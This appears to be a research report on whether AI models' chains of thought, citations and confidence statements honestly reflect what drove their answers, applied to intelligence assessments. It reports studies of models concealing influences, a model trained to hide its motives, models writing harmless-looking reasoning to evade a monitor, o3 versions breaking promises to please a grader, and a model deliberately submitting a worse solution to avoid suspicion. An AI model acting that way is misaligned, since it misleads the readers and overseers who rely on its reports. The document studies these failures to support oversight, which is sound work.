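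Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 runs when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and in 126 of 200 runs when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. For the first question, its stated reasoning correctly placed India in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. For the second, its stated reason was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Either argument might seem acceptable on its own, but no single rule for comparing places would produce both.

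The researchers used 4,834 pairs of questions and collected ten answers to each question from 15 models and a pretrained baseline. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to similar questions leaned toward yes or toward no by at least 5 percentage points.
- It did worse on the version whose correct answer went against that lean.

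OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49 percent of pairs. The rate was 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The researchers estimate that about 2 percent of the questions are still ambiguous after filtering, so small differences among the models with the lowest rates may mean little.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do almost perfectly here and still disclose only a quarter of the hints it used because the two figures have different denominators. A disclosure rate covers only the cases where a factor changed the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all the pairs, including the many where a lean toward yes or no had no effect. A model can therefore give in to an influence rarely but conceal it most of the times it does. An agency needs both figures to estimate how many assessments are affected and how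 many of those a reader could catch.

Arcuschin and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the models chose their answers before their reasons. Rewording a question might change which facts a model recalls, and the model might then reason faithfully from those facts to a different answer. Across the eight models with enough cases to compare, a median of 52 percent of the unfaithful pairs involved only changed facts, such as two release dates for the same film. In a median of 18 percent, the model used the same facts but changed its argument, which a difference in recall cannot explain.

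The same researchers also found false claims of rigor in answers to problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking had to find every positive whole number *n* for which an equation has solutions. It tried one example for *n* = 2, which failed, and then claimed that careful examination had ruled out every *n* from 2 upward. The final answer was correct, but the text contains no such examination. An assessment would mislead in the same way if it claimed to have weighed all available reporting when the model had relied on two cables.

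### Does an omission make an explanation unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava dispute what hint experiments measure. They argue that a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because the reasons it does give may be real. Any explanation in ordinary language, they argue, will leave things out because it has to compress a computation spread across a large network.

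One study tested three small models on three sets of questions with three types of hint. As in earlier work, at least 80 percent of the chains of thought accompanying a changed answer did not mention the hint. The study then applied other tests to those chains, such as deleting the text or making the model unlearn one of its steps. Many of the chains passed, more than half for some models, which means the written reasoning did affect the answer.

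Their next test was to sample each question 128 times and ask how likely it is that at least one of *k* explanations mentions the hint. They call this measure faithful@k:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here *n* is the number of runs that gave the hinted answer, *c* is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Google's gemma-3-4b-it reached nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. When the hints were in data tags or visual markings, more attempts made little difference for any of the three models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness for the professor hint is incompleteness, since the model can produce the missing reason given enough attempts.

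This evidence is weaker than it looks. Faithful@k cannot fall as *k* grows, so a rising curve is little evidence of faithfulness. A model that mentioned the professor at random in only 13 percent of its runs would do so at least once in 16 runs about 89 percent of the time. The judge that detected mentions had a precision of 36 percent, so most of the mentions it reported were not real, and each additional run gave it another chance to report a false one. The researchers repeated their deletion and unlearning tests on chains of thought without any hint-related words and got the same findings, but that check does not cover faithful@k. A policymaker also receives only one assessment, which may not come from a run that mentions the professor.

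Their best evidence comes from separating two ways a hint can affect the answer. Let p(question, chain) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading a given question and chain of thought.

direct effect = p(question with hint, original chain) − p(plain question, original chain)

indirect effect = p(plain question, chain written under the hint) − p(plain question, original chain)

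To measure the indirect effect, the researchers took a chain of thought the model had written under the hint's influence but without mentioning the hint, and attached it to the question with the hint removed. With the professor hint, this made the hinted answer more likely for all three models on all three sets of questions. The written reasoning therefore carried some of the hint's influence, rather than only justifying an answer the model had already settled on.

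Suppose an AI analyst reads the central banker's remark and, because of it, writes a one-sided case from the reserve figures, which then raises its judgment to "probably." The argument from the reserves helped produce that judgment, so on Zaman and Srivastava's evidence it would be wrong to call the reserves a pretense. But the remark determined which argument the model wrote, and the reader never learns about the remark.

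In a brief reply, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but maintain that any notable degree of it is still a dangerous risk. They have a better answer in their own definition of faithfulness, which requires completeness, so an explanation that leaves out a critical cause is unfaithful by definition. Much of the dispute is therefore about how to define faithfulness.

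Standard 1 largely answers the objection for assessments, because leaving out the decisive source is a failure whether one calls it unfaithful or incomplete. But the objection is right that a low disclosure rate shows only that important reasons are missing, not whether the stated reasons were real.

### From exam questions to assessments

None of these experiments used an intelligence assessment, and nearly all used questions with one correct answer. The closest substitute comes from *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 15 open-weight models questions on contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and let them answer in free text. The prompts also hinted at what the user would like to hear, for instance by indicating that the user was a liberal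 or a conservative.

The researchers varied where the cue appeared and what form it took. It appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool, as it would if an AI analyst searched a file. It was either an explicit summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer them. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether the answer took the user's side and, separately, whether the chain of thought stated an intention to tailor the answer, which is a stricter requirement than mentioning the cue.

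All 15 models stated that intention less often when the cue came from a tool than from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference than when they could read it in a summary. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The pattern held for at least one recent model, Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026. Inferred preferences were somewhat harder to make out, but most of the difference between inferred and summarized preferences remained when the researchers compared cues that models had rated about equally clear.

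An AI analyst would get most of its material in the less favorable form, as raw documents from a search tool. A policymaker's preferences could arrive the same way, in an email thread attached to a request. The directive requires judgments to be independent of those preferences, but if a model followed them without recording that it did so, a reviewer would have little evidence of their influence.

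The size of the effect is uncertain, however. Each scenario had two sides, and the researchers cued both in turn, so a model that ignored the cue and always picked a side would match it half the time. Answers matched the cue in 43 to 58 percent of the cases they counted. The researchers reduced this problem by removing cases where the model had already picked a side without a cue, but some of the remaining matches were probably coincidences that called for no disclosure. If cues from tools influence models less, more of the matches with those cues would be coincidences, and part of the gap would reflect weaker influence rather than less disclosure.

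Other evidence also suggests that disclosure could be lower in assessments than in the hint experiments. Most of those experiments examined the chain of thought, but policymakers read something closer to the answers, where Young, using word counts, found far fewer signs of the hint. In *Lie to Me*, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the cue that models disclosed least often was a claim that the model had given the same answer before, which resembles an earlier assessment by the same service. If models disclose helpful cues less often than harmful ones, they might be especially unlikely to disclose that a good source determined their answer.

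There are also reasons to expect higher disclosure rates. An assessment has to identify its sources, and a central banker's remark is a respectable source to cite. Assessments are also hard to write, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) finds that how much the written reasoning affects the answer depends on the task's difficulty.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested 11 models with hints that they had to decode, for example by working out an arithmetic expression. The models tended to write out their use of the hint in their chains of thought, even when they could have decoded it silently. Nobody had told the models to conceal anything, and the finding does not establish that the same reasoning would appear in a four-paragraph assessment.

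Measuring the rate in real assessments would also be harder. When a model gives contradictory answers about two rivers, at least one answer is wrong, which shows that the argument for it is flawed. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that subjective questions can have several valid arguments, so a biased judgment may come with reasons that nobody can fault. A good analyst could defend either "likely" or "roughly even chance" for the devaluation from the same file.

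The rates in these experiments range from about 25 to 90 percent for reasoning models and depend too much on the cue and the judge to serve as an estimate for intelligence work. The type of influence probably matters more than the average rate. Models seem more likely to disclose a document that an assessment is supposed to cite than the requester's known opinion or the service's earlier position, neither of which an analyst would offer as evidence.

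## Why would a model give reasons that were not its reasons?

A model may leave out the professor's opinion or the central banker's remark without meaning to hide it. It may have settled on an answer before writing any reasons, or worked backwards from an answer in the prompt. Its training may also have favored convincing justifications, whether or not they matched the model's actual reasons. Each of these can produce a post-hoc rationalization, a justification written to support a conclusion reached on other grounds.

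### Answers settled before the reasoning

For each token it processes, a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, that it uses in later steps of the computation. Researchers can train a separate program, called a probe, to predict the model's eventual answer from these activations. If the probe succeeds on activations from just before the chain of thought, the model already had information about its answer when it began writing its reasoning.

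Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built probes for five small models from Google and Alibaba, using questions with two possible answers. They averaged the activations that came before "yes" answers and those that came before "no" answers, and took the difference:

w = (average activations before "yes") − (average activations before "no")

The probe predicts "yes" more strongly the more closely the activations for a new question point in the direction of w. Cox and colleagues scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

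| Task | Probe's AUC, range over five models | Average change in accuracy from writing a chain of thought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | +1.2 points |
| Judging whether behavior is socially acceptable | 0.99 to 1.00 | −0.2 points |
| Judging whether a sports statement is plausible | 0.81 to 0.96 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | +9.7 points |

The probes did worst on logic questions, and Cox and colleagues infer that the models worked out those answers while writing. The sports questions complicate this account, because writing helped almost as much on them as on logic even though the probes predicted their answers much better. A chain of thought can therefore help even when a probe can predict the likely answer in advance.

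Predicting a model's answer doesn't prove that the model had already decided. Someone who knows an economist well can often predict her forecast before she opens the file, yet she may still reach it through honest reasoning. Cox and colleagues therefore tested whether the direction w affects the answer, by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote. This flipped answers more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions did. In one case, the altered model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, it stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow.

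They made this change at every token, including the answer itself, so some answers may have flipped because the change pushed the model directly toward the word "yes" or "no." They also had little success changing the answers of the one reasoning model they tried.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied whether a model would call a software tool. Their probes predicted the decision before the model had written any reasoning, with an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test. At the strongest setting, changing the activations flipped between 11 and 79 percent of decisions. In one example, the request was to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was a volume control. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. After the change,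 it reasoned that the user must need the volume control, and set the volume to 100.

An AI analyst makes a similar decision when it chooses whether to search the files again. If it makes that choice before writing out its reasoning, its chain of thought may include a paragraph on whether to look for contrary reporting, even though the paragraph had no effect on the decision.

### Easy questions and hard ones

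Much larger models also settle on some answers early, depending on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU, where most questions test recall, and on GPQA, where most require several steps of reasoning. At successive points in each chain of thought, the researchers tried to find the model's final answer by applying a probe to its activations, by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer, and by having a separate model judge whether the text so far indicated an answer.

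On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from early in the chain, long before the text revealed a conclusion. The researchers measured the gap between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the reader's did, so a value near zero means that the two improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so the probe's accuracy rose faster than the reader's even on the harder GPQA questions.

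Larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family also tended to hold the answer earlier on MMLU. If that pattern continues, a stronger model could reach an answer almost immediately on a question that once required step-by-step reasoning, and then explain it at length.

Some of the chains did reflect the model's actual reasoning. Boppana and colleagues found that passages of backtracking or sudden realization appeared almost only in responses where the probe also detected a large shift in the answer.

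A model can also settle on an answer partway through its reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured how likely a model was to give its final answer after each step of reasoning. The model typically moved from tentative guesses to a stable answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Later steps did not change the answer's probability, and stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with almost no loss of performance. If an AI analyst followed this pattern, its written justification might draw on arguments from the later steps, which are often more polished but did not influence its judgment.

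*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) found that models settled on an answer gradually when problems had many valid solutions. The researchers cut the reasoning at various points, had the model continue several times from each, and measured the share of continuations that reached the original answer. That share grew over much of the reasoning, with a rise of 11 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model, around the point where the model first wrote out a trial solution.

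An assessment often involves choosing among several defensible outcomes, so it may be more like these problems than like an exam question with a memorized answer. But a model may have learned from years of commentary that describes the government in question as habitually devaluing its currency. None of these experiments shows which of the two factors would matter more.

### Working backwards

A suggested answer can also determine the reasoning. The clearest example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examines Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps a model took to turn one prompt into one output. Researchers draw it from a simplified copy of the model whose parts stand for concepts they can often name, then check it by suppressing those parts in the original model and observing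 what changes.

The model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, which it cannot do reliably without a calculator. The prompt added that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model's text gave the cosine as 0.8 and then multiplied by 5 to reach 4, as if it had calculated the cosine first. The graph showed that the model had instead worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and then presenting that as the cosine so that the multiplication would give 4.

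When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the parts of the model that represented "4," "5" or division by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the model invented different steps to reach the new one.

They ran the same test on the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate. It got the right answer whatever the user suggested, although it sometimes second-guessed itself. This contrast is worrying for forecasts because nobody can calculate whether a government will devalue its currency, so an AI analyst may have no independent result to compare with the answer its requester expects.

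In a third case, the model worked on the cosine problem without a suggested answer. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues describe the answer as a guess, though they acknowledge their method could have missed some of the computation.

These are single cases, and the researchers chose them because the method worked. They estimate that attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The graphs also don't explain why the model used the suggested answer. The cases show that a model can work backwards from a suggested answer, but not how often this happens.

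### Many routes and one story

A model can also misdescribe its method when it has no suggested answer to follow. Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, but Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation and found that the model followed two routes at once. One estimated that the total was near 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to establish that the total ended in 5. The model combined these results to get 95.

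Barez and colleagues argue that this kind of mismatch is built into how language models work. A model processes information along many paths in parallel, but an explanation is a single sequence of sentences, so it usually follows one path and omits others that also affected the answer. Some paths are redundant. In one test the researchers describe, deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought on the square root of 144 left the answer at 12, because the model had other ways to reach it.

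Much of this evidence comes from small models, as the researchers acknowledge. The argument is also limited, because a faithful explanation need not list every computational path. An AI analyst whose judgment depended on the reserves, the central banker's remark and the government's history could say so in one sentence, however many calculations each involved. Parallel computation explains why a model might omit some of its method, but not, by itself, why it would omit the most important source.

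### What training rewards

A model first learns to explain by imitating human explanations. A finished report presents a judgment and then the evidence for it, whatever led the writer to that judgment. An analyst who acted on a hunch still cites the reserve figures. By training on millions of such texts, a model learns which reasons normally accompany which conclusions, and it can then supply suitable reasons for its own conclusions. Those texts don't describe how the model itself reaches a judgment, so learning to predict them cannot teach it to report that process accurately.

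Lindsey and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the sum. Training adjusted the model's weights in ways that produced methods of addition nobody designed, and the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations. Training never required the model's explanation to match its method.

Later training does not necessarily fix this. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores responses as a human judge would, and adjust the language model to score higher. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) points out that a reward model or human judge is given only the text, so neither can tell whether an explanation is faithful.

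The same study tested this implication by putting solutions in the prompt as a protected resource. The models performed better with the solutions than without them, but their chains of thought seldom mentioned the solutions. Using the reward model to guide the language model widened any existing gap between using the solutions and mentioning them.

A model may also learn to act on its beliefs about what the grader likes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. A model that aims to please its grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developer intends, as long as the grader and developer want the same thing. To tell these aims apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos.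 In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and in the other's, these preferences were reversed.

Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, but could finish only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
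| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In separate tests of coding style, later versions also sided more with the grader against users, the company's leadership and an invented European law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, their behavior changed comparatively little, which suggests that training had made them more sensitive to the grader in particular.

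This differs considerably from an AI analyst misstating its sources. Højmark and colleagues measured what models did, mostly on short programming tasks, not whether their explanations were faithful. They studied one training run, without the safety training that a released model would get. Many of the chains of thought also included explicit statements that the model was following the grader. In one example the researchers selected, the model reasoned at length about what the grader would accept and broke a promise, which was clear from its chain of thought but not from its final message to the user.

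The study does make one route to false justifications more plausible. Suppose a developer trains an AI analyst on drafts that an automatic grader scores against the tradecraft standards. Drafts score higher if they state a linchpin assumption, but the grader can't detect whether the judgment depended on it. Training would then favor stating a believable assumption every time. This could happen even if the model had no concept of a grader, though a model that had one might adapt faster when the agency changed its standards.

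### When the conclusion comes first

Human analysts can meet Standard 6, which puts the main message first, by working out the judgment before they write it down. Most language models generate text in reading order, so a model that begins directly with "the government will probably devalue" has generated the word "probably" before writing any of its reasons. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) describes this constraint for answers in general. The rest of the assessment continues a text that already contains the conclusion.

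This would plausibly make post-hoc rationalization more common in assessments, but that is an inference, because most experiments on the order of answers and reasons measure whether the answer changes or gets worse, not whether the reasons are faithful.

Whether a model gives its answer before or after its reasoning can change the answer. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) asked models the same questions in both orders and found that the two answers were often inconsistent. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested a prompt that guided a model through structured reasoning on a puzzle called the car wash problem, and found that the prompt's benefit disappeared when the model had to state its conclusion first.

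Results are more mixed for models that handle images as well as text. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoving via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) compared putting the reasoning first with putting the answer first, without allowing any other reasoning. Only larger models could reliably reason before answering, and putting the answer first led to fewer formatting errors. The order, the model's size, its training and the type of task all affected how faithful the reasoning was.

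The closest evidence on rationalization comes from *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026), which reports hint experiments on three small models. One hint was an expert's opinion and another was a data tag. For the third, the researchers inserted an answer as if the model had already given it, then asked the model to explain its reasoning and give a final answer. Models switched to the hinted answer more often with this third hint than with either of the other two. Hints also worked more often on commonsense questions than on algebra, where the model could check the result. A model that has just stated its judgment in the first line of an assessment is in a similar position, except that the judgment is its own and it may have had good grounds for it.

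A chain of thought can remove the problem if the model works out its judgment there before drafting and the assessment then reports the reasons that led to it. The opening sentence then states a conclusion the model has already reached by reasoning. This is most likely on hard questions, where the model needs the written reasoning to reach an answer.

A model may give reasons that were not its reasons because it had reached its conclusion before the chain of thought began. This can also happen when one model does the reasoning and passes only the judgment to another for drafting. The second model then has to find reasons for a conclusion it did not reach, which is almost exactly what Mirtaheri and Belkin asked their models to do.

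Even when a model writes its reasons first, it may have computed the answer before them. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, it represented "rabbit" as a possible last word before starting the second line, then wrote the line to end on that word. They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined. Some newer models, diffusion language models, don't generate text in reading order. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) found that these models can fix the final answer while the reasoning above it is still changing.

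### Inability, lack of training and concealment

A false justification can have at least three causes, only one of which resembles lying. First, a model may be unable to report a factor because no part of it represents that factor in a form it could put into words. The two routes to 95 may be an example. Researchers needed special tools to find them, and nothing suggests that the model could have described them if asked differently.

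In other cases, the model has the information but doesn't report it. Mirtaheri and Belkin took chains of thought that never mentioned the hint and trained probes on the activations at the end of each chain to identify which answer the hint had favored. For two of the three models, the probes were right more than 86 percent of the time. Probes applied before the chain began could predict whether the model would switch to the hinted answer about as accurately as a separate model that read the whole chain. These results don't prove that the models could have disclosed the hint, because a model can carry information without being able to describe how that information influenced its answer. But they are what one would expect if training had never taught the models to disclose it.

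Concealment also requires that the model leave something out because disclosing it would have negative consequences. Training can produce this behavior. Lindsey and colleagues describe a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The training also penalized the model for mentioning those biases, and the model learned to hide its motives when asked about them. Barez and colleagues cite a similar result, in which models rewarded for chains of thought that looked acceptable to a monitor learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

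Højmark and colleagues cite a case from outside such experiments. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks."

Most hint experiments involve no such penalty, but an agency could still accidentally teach a model to conceal its reasons. If its graders marked down any draft that admitted its judgment rested on a single unconfirmed remark, an AI analyst trained on those grades could raise its score by relying less on such remarks or by no longer mentioning them.

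## Do an assessment's citations, confidence levels and alternatives show what the model relied on?

To see what the devaluation judgment is based on, a policymaker can look at its sources, its confidence level, and the alternatives it rejects. But an AI analyst can write all three after it has settled on "probably." Each can be reasonable as a statement about the country and still misstate what the model relied on.

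### Citations

A reader may infer from a citation that the document supports the sentence and that the writer got the sentence from that document. Readers of an assessment need both to be true, because Standard 1 calls for the sources behind the judgment. With a language model, one can be true without the other, because the model can draw on what it learned in training as well as on the documents in its prompt.

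Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call the first property correctness and the second faithfulness. (Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means fetching documents and giving them to the model along with the question.) They count a citation as faithful only if the model had the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it.

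In their example, a model has to name the capital of Germany. One document in its prompt says the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that already knows the answer can write "Berlin" from memory and then look for a document containing that word. If it cites the nightlife document, a careful reader will notice that the citation is wrong. If it cites the one that names the capital, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and the text is identical to what a faithful model would have written.

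Some systems produce unfaithful citations by design, because they write the answer first and find documents for it in a separate step. An agency would create such a system by having one model draft an assessment and another add the source references.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which has a better chance of citing faithfully because Cohere trained it to answer from documents. Even this model first writes an answer without citations and then a version with them. The researchers had it answer real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages. They then copied a short phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, into a different passage and ran the question again. A model that cites the passage it used should not cite the altered one.

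When the phrase was inserted into a random passage, Command R+ cited that passage in 12 percent of cases. It did so in 57 percent of cases when the passage was one it had rated relevant but not cited, and in 55 percent when it had cited the passage for something else. These percentages seem to cover only the cases where the phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63 to 70 percent of the time.

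Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control that the original lacked. They subtracted the rate at which the model would have cited the passage anyway:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | phrase planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

In the main test, the researchers added four words to a retrieved passage that the model, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had not cited. The model's citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0 and 14.8 percent of cases on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1 percent on a third, and 2.9 percent on a set drawn from other web pages. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer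 but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. On one set of questions, the researchers chose 69 such passages, and the model still cited 58 of them after planting. Because it had cited all 69 before, those 58 citations are not evidence of unfaithfulness on their own. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the sentence that the phrase came from, planting raised the citation rate by 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues describe counting in this stricter way, so their 55 percent may not be inflated by citations the model had already made for other sentences.

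The control does not explain the difference between 57 percent in the first study and 15 percent or less in the second. Khan and Bhuyan used a much smaller model and counted every case, whether or not the phrase reappeared, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

Khan and Bhuyan's experiment shows that a few matching words can determine which document a model cites, even when its answer stays the same. It doesn't quite establish their conclusion that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia questions. As they acknowledge, the altered passage contains the words of the claim, so a model that cites it may just be following an instruction to answer from the passages. The test also misses some unfaithful citations. A model could answer from its training when asked who played the Joker and still cite the Ledger article every time, and the test would count that citation as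 faithful.

This could easily affect an assessment. Suppose three reports in the file repeat the central banker's remark, but only one comes from someone who heard it. If the AI analyst cites one of the others, the reader will judge the remark by the wrong source's access and motives.

Training a model to find correct answers doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original. The study was large enough to detect an improvement of about 7 percentage points, and the only statistically significant change was a 3-point decline for one agent on the web pages. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that rewarding outcomes improved disclosure of hints only up to a point. Khan and Bhuyan switched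 off the agents' search to keep the evidence constant, so the agents might behave differently in normal use.

Many published scores for "faithful" citations do not measure whether the model used the sources it cites. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a study of a small model that writes cited reports, defines faithfulness as the share of cited claims that the cited source supports, which Wallat and colleagues would call correctness. That share rose from 45 to 58 percent when the model received 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400. Even a share of 100 percent would not show that the model had used the sources.

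Proposals for intelligence work have the same gap. McMahon (2024), a senior US intelligence analyst, argues in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* that an AI tool must cite its source documents so that an analyst can match the information to the original and recreate the findings. An analyst who does this matching can catch invented and misquoted sources, but would not be able to tell if the AI analyst had quoted the reserve figures accurately and based its judgment on the remark instead.

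Even a faithful citation usually covers only one sentence. The AI analyst may have faithfully cited the report it used for "reserves have fallen for six months" but based the word "probably" on something else. Neither planting experiment measured whether a model can truthfully summarize which sources mattered most.

Citations are easier to check than confidence levels or alternatives. A reviewer with access to the file can read the cited document to see whether it supports the sentence, and the agency can rerun the task without that document to see whether the judgment changes.

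### Confidence levels

A confidence level such as "moderate" describes how well supported the judgment is, not the chance of a devaluation. The explanation that follows should show where the support is weak, so that the reader knows what new information would help.

To test whether a model's expressions of certainty reflect anything about the model, researchers often compare them with the consistency of its answers. They ask the same question many times and treat the share of answers that agree as the model's intrinsic confidence.

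Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed comparing this with how decisively the model words its answer. In simplified form:

gap = |decisiveness of the wording − intrinsic confidence|

Suppose a model dates a treaty to 1912 in half its runs and to 1915 in the other half, so its intrinsic confidence in 1912 is 0.5. If it writes "The treaty dates from 1912," its decisiveness is close to 1, and the gap between the two is about 0.5. The gap shrinks if the model adds that it is unsure. The measure penalizes too much hedging as well as too little. Yona and colleagues found that the models of the time conveyed their uncertainty poorly on several sets of factual questions.

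Newer work has refined how researchers measure the mismatch between a model's stated and intrinsic confidence, and has tried to reduce it. *MetaFaith* (2025) measures whether a model's wording matches its intrinsic confidence separately from whether that confidence matches its accuracy. This matters because a model can accurately state how confident it is in an answer that is wrong.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) found that even strong models often gave unhedged answers to questions they answered differently from one run to the next. The researchers collected a model's own answers, added hedges that matched how much those answers varied, and trained the model on these hedged answers. It then hedged more faithfully, without a change in how much its answers varied. The method also worked when the model expressed its uncertainty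 as a number.

Models can learn to report how consistent their answers are, but the directive means something different by a confidence level. Suppose an AI analyst runs on the devaluation file 20 times and writes "probably" every time, because every run relies on the same unconfirmed remark. Its intrinsic confidence is very high, and a model trained by Eikema and colleagues' method would be right, by that measure, to express high confidence. An analyst following the directive should report low confidence, because the judgment depends on one weak source.

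Conversely, an AI analyst might alternate between "likely" and "roughly even chance" because its estimate is close to 55 percent, the boundary between the two terms, even though the evidence for that estimate is excellent. These points about assessments are inferences, because Eikema and colleagues and Yona and colleagues tested questions with factual answers.

*Testing Time*, a study by NSPDI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, comes closer to an analyst's work. It tested 13 models on reasoning about time series (measurements taken over time, such as monthly reserve figures). The models struggled to express uncertainty and to document how they reached their conclusions. When they had more time to reason, their judgments often became more convoluted and less reliable.

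Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Calibration describes a set of forecasts as a whole and doesn't show how the model arrived at any of them.

Suppose an AI analyst has learned from its training data that governments in a particular position devalue their currencies about 65 percent of the time. It gives a devaluation a 65 percent chance, then explains that it can't be surer because the latest reserve figures are two months old. Over a hundred such forecasts, its probabilities might be very well calibrated. The explanation would still be false, because newer figures would not have changed the estimate. An intelligence service that believed it might send officers to obtain those figures, and the next draft would give the same estimate, perhaps with a different explanation.

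An experiment with human analysts shows how much probability estimates can improve without any change in the reasons behind them. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), 50 British intelligence analysts estimated the chances that a captive belonged to each of four tribes. The four chances should have added up to 100 percent, but the average total was 154 percent in one group and 177 in the other.

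The researchers adjusted each analyst's numbers by the smallest amount that made them add up to 100 percent, so 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent became 15, 25, 35 and 25 percent. This reduced the average error by 35 percent. Averaging the adjusted numbers across all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 percent, although averaging reduced the error of randomly generated numbers to a similar degree. The correction used only the numbers, so it would have worked equally well whatever reasons the analysts gave. An agency could correct an AI analyst's probabilities in the same way, and the resulting good forecasts would not be evidence that its explanations were true.

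An agency can only partly check an assessment's stated confidence. It can compare the wording with repeated runs, and the probabilities with what eventually happens. To check the stated cause of the uncertainty, it would have to remove that cause and see whether the confidence level changed. If the stated cause was outdated reserve figures, for example, it would supply newer ones.

### Alternatives

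Suppose the assessment adds that the government might instead impose controls on moving money abroad, but that this is less likely because controls would take months to organize. The reader will infer that the analyst seriously considered this alternative and that it was live, meaning that different evidence could have made it the main judgment.

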